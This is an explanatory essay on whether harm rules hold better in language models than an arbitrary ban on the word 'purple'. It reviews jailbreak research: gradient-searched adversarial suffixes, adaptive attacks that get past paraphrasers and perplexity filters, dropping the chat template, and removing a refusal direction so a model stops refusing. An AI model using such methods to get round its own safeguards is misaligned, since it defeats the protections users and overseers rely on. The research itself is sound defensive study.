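# Are harm categories easier to enforce on a language model than arbitrary banned words?

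## What is being compared, and why would the difference matter?

Companies that turn large language models into chat assistants limit what the assistants may produce, and most of those limits concern harm. If a developer gave the same model two rules, "never say purple" and "never help anyone build a weapon", which would be easier to enforce?

The colour rule seems easier to enforce, because a text search settles whether an answer contains "purple". No such test exists for the weapon rule, since a chemistry lesson can shade into a recipe and a request can describe a device without naming it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that non-experts struggle even to judge whether "instructions for building a bomb" would yield a useful design.

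There is a case, however, that the weapon rule is easier to enforce. A model learns from human writing, which mostly treats bombs and poisons as dangerous and hardly ever treats purple that way. If the model has picked up something like a notion of harm before anyone trains it to refuse, training on the weapon rule could build on that notion, while training on the colour rule could not.

The difference matters because researchers use arbitrary word bans to test methods meant to enforce harm categories. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tried to stop models from producing the word "purple". They broke the training-based defences they tested and concluded that there is serious doubt about whether such methods can enforce more complicated rules. If harm categories are much easier to enforce than arbitrary word bans, the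 purple test is weaker evidence for that conclusion.

The colour rule is a *lexical ban*, which prohibits a particular word or string regardless of what it is used to say. The weapon rule covers a *harm category*, where the prohibition depends on meaning or consequence. Wording is a poor guide to harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give "how to kill the lights in my room?" as an example of a harmless request containing a violent verb, and someone seeking a poison could ask for it in neutral laboratory terms.

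The ban on "purple" targets a single word and is arbitrary, while the weapon rule targets meaning and is presumably familiar from training. Other rules combine these properties differently. A ban on a racial slur also targets a single word, but a model's training data presumably includes plenty of text that condemns the slur. A ban on all discussion of gardening targets meaning, like the weapon rule, but is as arbitrary as the ban on "purple". If the weapon rule held better, the reason might be its familiarity or its focus on meaning, and testing only these two rules would not show which.

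### How a prohibition gets into a model

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, they feed it text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the text better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. The result is a *base model*, which is not yet an assistant. For example, it may continue a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training data (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026).

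Later training turns this next-word predictor into an assistant that answers users. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the next-word training on a much smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant replies well to a user. They then usually train on preferences by collecting pairs of answers to the same prompt, marking one as better, and adjusting the model to favour the better kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this by training a second model to score answers, while direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on the pairs.

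*Safety fine-tuning* is the part of this later training that teaches a model to avoid or refuse certain outputs. A developer could use the same method for either rule, marking as the worse answer either weapon recipes or any answer that contains "purple". The procedure works the same way whatever the reason for the prohibition, so any advantage of the weapon rule has to come from what the base model already contains.

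### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers study what a base model contains by looking at its internal activity. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. A *representation* is a pattern in those numbers that carries some piece of information.

Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as *directions*, that is, as vectors in this activity along which one property varies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extract one by simple arithmetic. They run a model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, average the activity over each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract:

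$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}$ points from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. In a chat model, the harmful requests are also the ones that the model refuses, so $\mathbf{r}$ might track harm, refusal, or both. A *harmfulness direction* separates harmful from harmless requests inside the model. A *refusal direction* is one whose strength controls whether a chat model refuses. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues look at harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

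A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to test whether they can read a property from it. For example, they might train one on the activity from a few hundred requests, labelled malicious or normal, and then test whether it can label new ones correctly. If it can, the information is present in an accessible form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

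For that, researchers turn to *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction while it runs. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activity at some point, adding gives $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$. Removing means subtracting whatever part of $\mathbf{x}$ lies along the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

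where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one. If a model starts refusing harmless requests when someone adds a direction, and stops refusing harmful ones when someone removes it, then the direction plays a causal part in refusal. A probe alone could never establish that.

### Definition and enforcement

Kim and colleagues split every defence into two parts. The *definition* says which outputs are forbidden, and *enforcement* is whatever stops the system from producing them, whether by training the model, screening or rewriting prompts, or checking answers before they go out. The outputs that really are unsafe form a set $\mathcal{D}^*$, which the developer approximates with a working definition $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. For weapons the two sets never quite match, and an attacker can aim for dangerous outputs that the working definition misses. For a ban on the word "purple", the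 sets match by construction, so any failure is a failure of enforcement.

Toy rules are attractive because they separate what a model should refuse from whether its refusals survive pressure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on harmful outputs confuses the two. For example, some benchmarks treat copyright compliance as a security property, although some developers never restricted their models from reproducing existing text. A poor score may then reflect a design choice rather than a weak defence. Harmful outputs are also harder to score than a banned word such as "purple", which can be detected without a judge. Researchers mostly rely on other language models to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Schwinn and colleagues warn that those judges are often barely more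 accurate than guesswork.

Kim and colleagues measure enforcement by the *Defense Success Rate*, the share of test prompts on which the forbidden output does not appear:

$$\text{DSR} = \Pr_{x \sim A}\left[L(x) \notin \mathcal{D}^*\right]$$

Here $L(x)$ is the system's response to prompt $x$, and $A$ is the source of the prompts. If the banned word appears in the responses to 5 prompts in 100, the rate is 95%. Interpreting that rate requires knowing $A$, which might be a list of everyday questions or a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past the restrictions. The most severe test is an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. If the defence rejects prompts that look like gibberish, the attacker hides the gibberish in ordinary prose. Since a defence should hold against every attack, its score on any one attack is an upper bound on its real strength.

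Whether harm categories are easier to enforce than arbitrary banned words is an interesting question only when the model itself has to follow the rule. A developer can enforce a ban on the word "purple" by checking each finished answer for that string and blocking the ones that contain it. This slows responses somewhat, but it works regardless of what the model represents.

### The pretrained-concept objection

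The reasoning from toy rules to real ones runs from the easy case to the hard case. If a method cannot enforce a rule that fits in three words, it will hardly enforce one whose boundaries nobody can state. Rando and colleagues put the general version bluntly: without progress on carefully scoped, formal problems, there is little hope for the broader and fuzzier ones. This takes for granted that a rule which is easier to *define* is at least no harder to *enforce*. The pretrained-concept objection denies it. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

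1. Models represent harmfulness before any safety training.
2. Safety training attaches refusal to that representation.
3. An arbitrary banned word has no comparable starting point.
4. This difference governs how well a ban holds.
5. Therefore, failure on a banned word is weak evidence about harm policies.

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) asserts premises 1 and 2. It claims that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and that what it calls alignment then links those concepts to words of refusal. This claim is about harm, so a conclusion about "purple" also requires premises 3 and 4, and it depends most on premise 4. Someone could accept that models already have a concept of harm before alignment, and that "purple" has no equivalent, but still deny that this determines which ban holds, because an attacker who can break the link between the concept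 and the refusal doesn't need to disturb the concept.

The answer also depends on what "concept" means. The word can cover at least three things: the *content* (what a bomb is and how it works, or what colour red and blue paint make), the *status* of that content as forbidden or bad, and the *action* that is supposed to follow, such as declining to answer.

If "concept" means content, premise 3 is false. Models have an excellent concept of purple, which they can connect with grapes and emperors, and the word itself is about as sharp a target as a prohibition could have. But pretraining gives them no reason to treat the word as off-limits. The objection therefore has to be about status, and premise 1 has to be read the same way. A base model must represent helping with explosives as harmful, not just represent explosives in rich detail. This is fairly hard to show, because if the harmful requests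 in an experiment are about hacking and bombs while the harmless ones are about yoga and cookery, a probe could sort them perfectly by topic without detecting harmfulness.

Recognising a request's status can also be separate from acting on it, since a person can recognise a request as wrong and still go along with it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws the same distinction for models, between recognising harm and carrying out a refusal, and Zhao and colleagues argue that models encode the two separately. If so, a head start on status does not automatically give a head start on action, and the argument needs premise 2.

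The two rules also require different actions. A model can decline a request for a weapon once, at the start. Under the colour rule, a helpful model asked what colour red and blue make has to give a full answer while avoiding the obvious word throughout. That may well be harder for reasons unrelated to concepts.

### Three senses of "easier"

"Easier to enforce" might mean that the ban takes *less training data*. Harm categories would most likely show an advantage here, because if the model already represents harm, a modest number of examples might be enough to connect that representation to refusal. Raw counts from existing models are a poor guide. The training recipe in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes about 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations, and another 26,000 among 270,000 preference pairs, whereas Kim and colleagues trained on fewer than three thousand questions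 about purple. But the larger collection covers many kinds of harm and wasn't designed to find the smallest number needed. A fair comparison would train the same model on both kinds of rule and count the examples each needs to reach the same standard.

"Easier to enforce" can also mean *better coverage of ordinary prompts*. Training never includes everything that users will ask, so a ban has to carry over to new topics and phrasings. A model with a general notion of harm might extend a rule against pipe bombs to a device that its training never mentioned. The colour rule needs less of this extension because the forbidden word is always the same, though the questions that lead to it vary widely. The model also has to keep answering harmless questions. Kim and colleagues remark that a system that always answers "I don't know" is perfectly safe and useless, so a ban that holds only because the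 model refuses to discuss anything, including lighting and grapes, should not count as easy to enforce.

*Resistance to attackers* concerns the worst prompt that a determined person can find, whereas coverage is an average over the prompts that people happen to send. A rule can therefore have very good coverage and still resist attackers very badly. Security researchers treat resistance as a separate problem. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a category for attempts to circumvent the restrictions on a generative system's outputs. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists shaping refusals and hardening a model against adversarial inputs as separate training objectives.

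A pretrained notion of harm could help in one of these senses but not in another. For example, it might cut the training data tenfold without making the model any harder to attack. The objection depends on resistance to attack, because Kim and colleagues base their conclusion on failures under attack. Evidence that models learn harm rules quickly, or apply them sensibly to everyday questions, would support premise 4 only if those advantages carried over to prompts designed to defeat the rules.

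## What happened when researchers tried to stop models saying "purple"?

Kim and colleagues ran the purple experiment in 2024 on three chat models with seven billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama-2-chat, and an instruction-tuned version of the original Llama, which they call Llama-IT. These models were small even then and developers have since replaced them several times, so the scores don't measure how current systems perform. The results still matter because the ban held under some conditions and failed under others, and the argument about harm policies depends on which conditions those were.

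The rule was very crude. It banned answers containing "purple" or "Purple" but allowed any other spelling.

### Training the ban

The researchers needed questions that would lead a model to say "purple", so they asked ChatGPT for batches of fifty questions containing the word. They rotated through 17 topics, such as food, sport, fairy tales and philosophy, because the questions came out very similar without a set topic. This gave them 3,552 questions, of which they used 2,841 for training, 426 for choosing between training settings and 285 for the final test. One question is about which NBA team wears purple, and another is about whether people can trust their perception of a purple object. Llama-IT used "purple" in over 80% of its answers to questions that contained the word, but in only about half of its answers to questions that had purple as the answer without containing the word.

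Before any training against the word, the models said "purple" in response to nearly nine in ten test questions. The Defense Success Rate was 11.6% for Llama-IT, 10.9% for Vicuna and 15.1% for Llama-2-chat.

For the training data, the researchers had ChatGPT write two answers to each question, one with the word and one without, and marked the answer without it as better, so the labels contain no errors of judgement. The answers are a bit strange, though. The preferred reply to a request for popular purple fruits is "Eggplants". When a question asks which character in Cinderella wears a purple gown, the preferred reply mentions the stunning gown in Cinderella's transformation but doesn't answer directly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers focus more on the word than on the question.

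They then trained each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that works directly on pairs of answers. For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigned before training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The bracket grows as the model shifts probability from the answer with "purple" to the one without. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. The researchers kept training well after the reward margin, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$, had levelled off, so stopping too early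 can't explain the later failures.

How well the ban worked depended on the training settings. With the gentlest settings, Llama-IT avoided the word on only 35.2% of the validation questions and Vicuna on 20.2%. With the best settings, all three models scored 100% on the test questions. Each training run took less than an hour on a single A100 graphics processor, and a tenth of the training questions, about 280, was enough to reach 100%. The training used a technique known as LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones, about two million for a Llama model of this size.

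The models learned an arbitrary ban almost perfectly, from little data and at little cost. On ordinary questions like these, a harm rule could hardly have done better. The 100% result didn't come from a hard test of coverage, because the test questions came from the same generator and the same 17 topics as the training questions. The researchers also didn't measure how useful the trained models remained, and discarded only those that had plainly broken down, for example by producing gibberish. The surviving models answered coherently. For example, when asked what colour red and blue make, Llama-IT described a colour intermediate between the two.

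Reinforcement learning gave slightly worse results. The researchers used a method called PPO, with a reward of 5 for any answer without "purple" and 0 for any answer with it. Llama-IT scored 100% on the test questions, Vicuna 99.6% and Llama-2-chat 90.9%. PPO also produced more broken models, often ones that returned blank answers, which earn the full reward.

Of the training results, the French ones matter most to the pretrained-concept objection. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and counted how often the models wrote "violet", the French word for purple, which the ban doesn't cover. DPO raised the share of French answers without "violet" from 17.5% to 98.2% for Llama-IT, from 23.9% to 99.6% for Vicuna, and from 36.5% to 98.6% for Llama-2-chat. Selection explains part of this increase, because the researchers used French scores to choose between training settings,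 but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Among the Llama-2-chat settings with a perfect English score on the validation questions, the lowest French score was 74.9%, about double the model's score before DPO.

The models seem to have learned something closer to "avoid naming this colour" than to "avoid these six letters". If so, the training drew on what they had already learned about purple, including its name in another language, even though nothing in pretraining had marked the word as forbidden. The training may instead have made them avoid all colour words, which would also fit the published scores.

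### Attacking the trained models

The attacker in this experiment knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters. The researchers defend this generous assumption by arguing that attacks developed on one model often work on others. They used GCG, an existing automated search that attaches a string of tokens to a question and keeps changing the string to make the answer more likely to begin with "Purple". The resulting strings mostly look like gibberish. The researchers optimised each string on ten training questions and then tried it on the whole test set.

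When a string was attached to the prompt, the DPO-trained models avoided "purple" at most 3.5% of the time, and the PPO-trained models at most 1.8%.

The researchers then tried *adversarial training*, which means including examples of the attack in the training data. They collected successful attack strings (ten according to the main text, twenty according to the appendix), attached them to half of the training prompts, and continued DPO. The retrained models scored 100% against ten strings not used in training, but those strings had been found by attacking the earlier models. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, the ban collapsed again.

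The table gives the Defense Success Rate at each stage, in per cent, as Kim and colleagues report it.

| Model | Undefended, ordinary questions | DPO, ordinary questions | DPO, optimised strings | Adversarial training, strings found on the earlier model | Adversarial training, new strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 11.6 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 100.0 | 8.7 |
| Vicuna | 10.9 | 100.0 | 3.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
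| Llama-2-chat | 15.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 7.7 |

The last column shows that the trained models did worse under attack than the undefended models did on ordinary questions. Judged by that column alone, the training achieved nothing, but the column leaves out how much harder the attacker had to work for each success. The next table gives the length of the attack string in tokens and the number of search steps.

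| Model | Undefended | After DPO | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
| Llama-2-chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps |

For Llama-IT, the number of steps needed for an attack rises at every stage, and the last attack took 23 times as many as the first. The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. Vicuna seems to have become easier to attack after adversarial training, but the two columns aren't really comparable, because the step counts after DPO are averages over thirty strings, while those after adversarial training are for the single best string. For Llama-2-chat after DPO, the researchers had to start the search from a handwritten string, and the last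 figure in its row comes from an attack with a special advantage, described below.

Finding an attack string took an average of 12 hours on one A100, compared with less than an hour to train the ban. But the attacker only has to find the string once, and can then attach it to almost any question. On Llama-IT, a larger training set slowed the search down, but with enough extra steps the search still brought the defence's success rate to zero.

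Adversarial training also unintentionally weakened the ban on the French word "violet". The French scores fell from 98.2% to 68.1% for Llama-IT, from 98.6% to 73.3% for Llama-2-chat, and from 99.6% to 24.6% for Vicuna, about where Vicuna had started before any training. The extra training may have tied the ban more closely to the English word, but Kim and colleagues conclude only that hardening a model against one kind of attack may weaken it elsewhere.

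### The model that would not say it

Llama-2-chat was the exception. Nothing the researchers tried made the adversarially trained version write "purple" or "Purple" as long as they kept the chat template, the fixed format that marks where the user's message starts and stops. They ran the automated search for up to 3,000 steps, wrote prompts by hand, and combined the two. The closest they got was odd capitalisation, such as "PUrPLE". When they dared the model to say purple repeatedly, it replied "prul".

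The researchers reached the 7.7% in the table by leaving out the template during the search. Someone who has the model's parameters can do this, but a user of a hosted chat service usually can't, because the provider adds the template. None of the attacks they tested that such a user could carry out made this one model break an arbitrary ban.

A failed search for attacks is weak evidence of safety when the search method is poor. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe automated search over text as extremely inefficient and "close to random search". They add that the best attacks now often come from human experts. The researchers in the "purple" study did try attacks by hand, but a handful of people working on one model for one paper is a limited test.

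Under the experiment's definition, "PUrPLE" counts as a success for the defence, though anyone reading the answer would say that the model had produced the forbidden word. The definition is perfect here because the researchers stipulated that it was. A company that wanted to keep "purple" out of its product would have to define the ban itself, including whether it covered variations in capitals, spaces between letters, and "violet".

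### Screening the prompts

Kim and colleagues also tested three defences that act on the prompt, each on top of the DPO-trained models:

- A paraphraser (ChatGPT) rewrites every prompt, which tends to destroy a string of gibberish.
- Four sample exchanges, placed before the prompt, show an assistant declining to answer questions about purple.
- A filter rejects prompts with high *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a piece of text.

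All three kept the 100% Defense Success Rate on ordinary questions. In the table, the number before each arrow is the rate against the strings that had already beaten the DPO-trained models, and the number after it is the rate against an attack adapted to that defence.

| Defence | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | 100.0 → 10.2 | 100.0 → 37.5 | 99.6 → 17.9 |
| Sample refusals | 0.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 6.7 | 1.8 → 0.0 |
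| Perplexity filter | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 6.7 | 100.0 → 24.2 |

The adaptations were simple. To get past the paraphraser, the researchers added a request to copy the string unchanged. To get past the perplexity filter, they padded the prompt with bland everyday prose until almost every attack looked more natural than any of the genuine questions. The old strings no longer worked on Vicuna when sample refusals were added, so the researchers reran the search with the refusals in place. They also tried instructing the models never to output the word. This stopped 86.3% of the existing strings on Llama-2-chat but hardly any on the other two models, and a new search cut the Llama-2-chat figure to 0.7%.

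The pretrained-concept objection barely applies to the perplexity result. The filter measures whether a prompt looks like natural text, regardless of which output the developer has banned, so a padded prompt would get past it just as easily if it asked for a poison recipe. The paraphraser is a less clear case because ChatGPT, which does the rewriting, has its own safety training. It might decline to rewrite a request for a weapon, but it has no reason to decline to rewrite a question about grapes.

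### Checking the answers

The only defence that never failed was a string check on the finished answer. For "purple" this works by construction, and Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) call it "perfectly robust" in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, the first version of their paper. In the second version, they asked how well the same method would work for harm.

DecodingTrust, a benchmark that includes a test of toxic language, counts an answer as toxic when an automated scoring service called Perspective API rates it above 0.5. The researchers used the same service as a filter and replaced every answer rated above 0.5 with an apology. Toxicity across five models, which had ranged from 32.0% to 92.1%, fell to zero. This was nearly inevitable, since the same service both filtered and scored the answers. The filter did not change any model's score on a sample of 300 questions from SQuAD,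 a standard reading-comprehension set.

Kim and colleagues relate this to harm benchmarks in general, most of which contain a fixed mechanical definition of an unsafe answer. Several early studies counted an answer as unsafe if it lacked phrases such as "I'm sorry". A fair amount of research on enforcing harm policies therefore scored models on a word rule about as arbitrary as the ban on "purple".

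The results were much worse when the researchers filtered Llama-2-chat's answers to the SQuAD questions with a different harm classifier, from the benchmark HarmBench. This classifier is a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained to reproduce GPT-4's classifications. It rejected 64.3% of the answers, and the F1 score, which measures how much the answers overlap with the correct ones, fell from 51.7 to 16.8. Rejecting the same share at random would have left a score of about 18.5, so the classifier was, if anything, slightly more likely to reject a good answer than a bad one. The answers it labelled harmful included a quarterback's best rating and the first two destinations of Huguenot emigrants (Switzerland and the Netherlands).

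The test is hard on the classifier, which was trained on verdicts about adversarial attacks, not on questions about football or the Huguenots. A company that wanted an output filter would presumably train it on ordinary traffic as well. Even so, a filter for a category of harm, unlike a filter for "purple", has to take its definition from people or another model, and it inherits their mistakes. The banned word is therefore clearly easier to enforce for the system as a whole, though the pretrained-concept objection concerns only the model's own behaviour.

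### From purple to harder rules

Kim and colleagues state their inference most fully in the conclusion of the second version, where they write that the failure on purple "casts serious doubt on whether such methods will work for even more complicated definitions". The wording in the abstract is milder ("casting doubt on whether enforcement algorithms can be robust for more complicated definitions"). They do not claim in either place to have shown that any harm policy fails.

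In the first version, Kim and colleagues wrote that the results "cast serious doubt on whether the current paradigm is worth pushing on", referring to fine-tuning a model and filtering its inputs. They concluded that "jailbreaking is best solved by improving our definitions, not through focusing on enforcement", because no enforcement method can succeed with a bad definition, while checking outputs is already enough with a good one. In the second version, they softened this into a call for progress on both definitions and enforcement. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking with the Purple Problem*, a shorter workshop version by Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, specifies that the defences fail "under adaptive attacks and increasing compute" and recommends the purple rule as a testbed for other methods.

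Oddly, Kim and colleagues state the assumption behind the inference in the bolder version. They recommend simple definitions there because they isolate the weaknesses that are "likely to persist in real problems with more complex definitions". The pretrained-concept objection contradicts this assumption, and a remark in the first version even lends the objection some support. When discussing the limits of output filters, the researchers concede that fine-tuning might "implicitly regularize against weaknesses in the definition", which means that a trained model may behave more sensibly than the flawed definition it learned from. They don't connect this to pretraining or consider whether it would make a harm rule hold better than a ban on a colour word.

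The experiment can't show whether harm categories are easier to enforce than arbitrary banned words, because it didn't test a harm category. Nobody trained the same three models on the same number of question pairs about a topic such as weapons and then ran the same search against them. Other researchers have since tested defences on the single topic of bomb-making, but in a separate study.

A matched comparison of the colour rule and the weapon rule would be harder to set up than it sounds. The models would ideally start with no safety training, which would otherwise give the weapon rule an advantage unrelated to pretraining. Success rates might also be the wrong measure, because if determined attackers can break both rules almost every time, any difference would show up in the number of search steps they need. The two targets are also unequal, because an answer that opens with "Purple"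 has already broken the colour rule, while one that opens by agreeing to help with a weapon has not yet revealed anything dangerous, and the model could still refuse or write something useless.

There appears to be no published rerun of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, and no published review that raises the pretrained-concept objection against it. The closest thing is a reply by Rando and colleagues to possible critics of their pessimism. They note that some researchers hope to find directions inside a model that signal any kind of undesired behaviour, and to block it there. They answer that similar methods could detect manipulated images until newer attacks got around them, and that other work has already shown such methods failing on language models. This reply addresses whether a defence built on a model's internal concepts survives attack, but not whether a rule against harm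 is easier to enforce than a ban on an arbitrary word. They also grant that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think that nearly all of the improvement has come in average cases rather than the worst ones.

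## Do models represent harmfulness before they are trained to refuse?

The purple experiment started from finished chat models and measured only what they wrote, so it can't show what a base model already represents before it is trained to follow a ban. Premises 1 and 2 of the pretrained-concept objection are that base models already represent harmfulness and that safety training attaches refusal to that representation. Much of the evidence for both comes from simple arithmetic.

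### Finding a direction by subtraction

Researchers call the subtraction that produces a direction the difference-of-means method. A real model's activity has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that two harmful prompts produce the activity (4, 6) and (6, 4), while two harmless ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so the direction is

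$$\mathbf{r} = (5, 5) - (2, 1) = (3, 4)$$

This vector has length 5, and dividing by the length gives $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. To score a prompt, a researcher projects its activity $\mathbf{x}$ onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The harmful average scores 7 and the harmless average scores 2. A new prompt with activity (6, 2) scores

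$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x} = 0.6 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 2 = 5.2$$

which is closer to 7 than to 2, so the method puts the prompt on the harmful side. Researchers often divide the score by the length of $\mathbf{x}$ as well. This gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores how strong the activity is overall. For the new prompt it is about 0.82.

A difference in wording can distort the direction as easily as a difference in topic. If all the harmful prompts were commands and all the harmless ones were questions, $\mathbf{r}$ would point partly from questions to commands, and nobody could tell that from the vector alone.

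### From chat models back to base models

Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and for each token of the chat template that follows the user's request. They kept the candidate that did most to stop refusals when removed and to cause them when added, provided it changed little else. Because they chose the direction for its effect on refusal, it may not be the one that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

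Removing the direction cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3 8B Instruct refused from 95% to 1%, and the share of its answers that a safety classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, and it called a list of present continuous verbs "illegal and unethical". It might be that the direction makes the model represent a request as harmful, or these excuses might be stock phrases that come with any refusal. Arditi and colleagues leave this open and note that their "refusal direction" could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

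In an appendix to the same paper, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through four chat models and the pretrained base models they were built from. They measured how closely the activity at the last token lined up with the direction taken from the corresponding chat model. In both the base and chat models, cosine similarity was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. They conclude that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists.

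The direction taken from the chat model controls refusal in that model, so finding it active in the base model supports premise 2 as well as premise 1. A direction computed from the base model would be weaker evidence for premise 2, because it might separate the two sets of prompts and have nothing to do with refusal.

This is weaker evidence that the base model represents *harm*. Fine-tuning probably leaves much of a model's activity in place, so a direction that separates two sets of prompts in a chat model will tend to separate them in its base model too, even if the direction tracks topic rather than harm. The appendix also reports no steering experiments, only measurements, so it doesn't show that the base model uses the direction for anything.

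*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports linear probes trained directly on the base version of Llama-3-8B and on two variants with safety training. The researchers used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and 300 harmless ones from Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions. The probes easily told the two groups apart in all three models, even though the models differed in how safely they answered. The researchers conclude only that safety training preserves accessible distinctions "between these input sets". This caution is sensible because AdvBench and Alpaca differ in more than harm.

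### Judging a request and refusing it

If models represented harm and refusal as the same thing, it would be hard to say that a base model that doesn't refuse represents harm. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two in three chat models, Llama-2-chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B. They first removed the chat template tokens that follow the request, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models had still processed the whole request, so whether they refuse may be determined only when they process the template tokens.

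The researchers therefore compared activity at two places, the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At each place they averaged the activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by which average their activity $\mathbf{h}$ resembled more:

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

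The informative cases are those where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, both kinds mostly landed on the side that matched whether the request was actually harmful. At the end of the template, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. In Llama-2, this change appeared only in the later layers.

Zhao and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1. For comparison, cosine similarity with the refusal direction averaged 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them.

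Both directions lead to refusal, so this doesn't show that they represent different things. To separate them, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests pushed the answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests produced "No". The harmfulness direction therefore doesn't merely favour negative words, because adding it leads to refusal in ordinary use but pushes the model towards "Certainly" here.

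This is the best evidence that some models represent harmfulness separately from an impending refusal. It also suggests how to read premise 2. Safety training seems to link the harmfulness direction to the refusal direction, so that the first triggers the second. It doesn't seem to turn one into the other, since the two barely overlap. The link varies in strength. In Qwen2 and Llama-2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did.

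When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. Among harmful requests that the original models had wrongly accepted, the scores put 93.9% on the harmful side in Llama-2, but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The researchers used a cut-off of zero, which they say may be wrong. Even so, these scores don't support a general claim that Llama-3 and Qwen2 recognised the harm and answered anyway.

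All three are chat models, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about pretraining. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work track the harmfulness representation through a model's training.

### Producing harmful text is a different ability

One group has followed something through training, and its result looks at first like bad news for the objection. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken version of a model and gave each parameter $W$ the score

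$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model finds the harmful answer improbable. A negative score means that setting the parameter to zero would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers took the parameters with the most negative scores, spared those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

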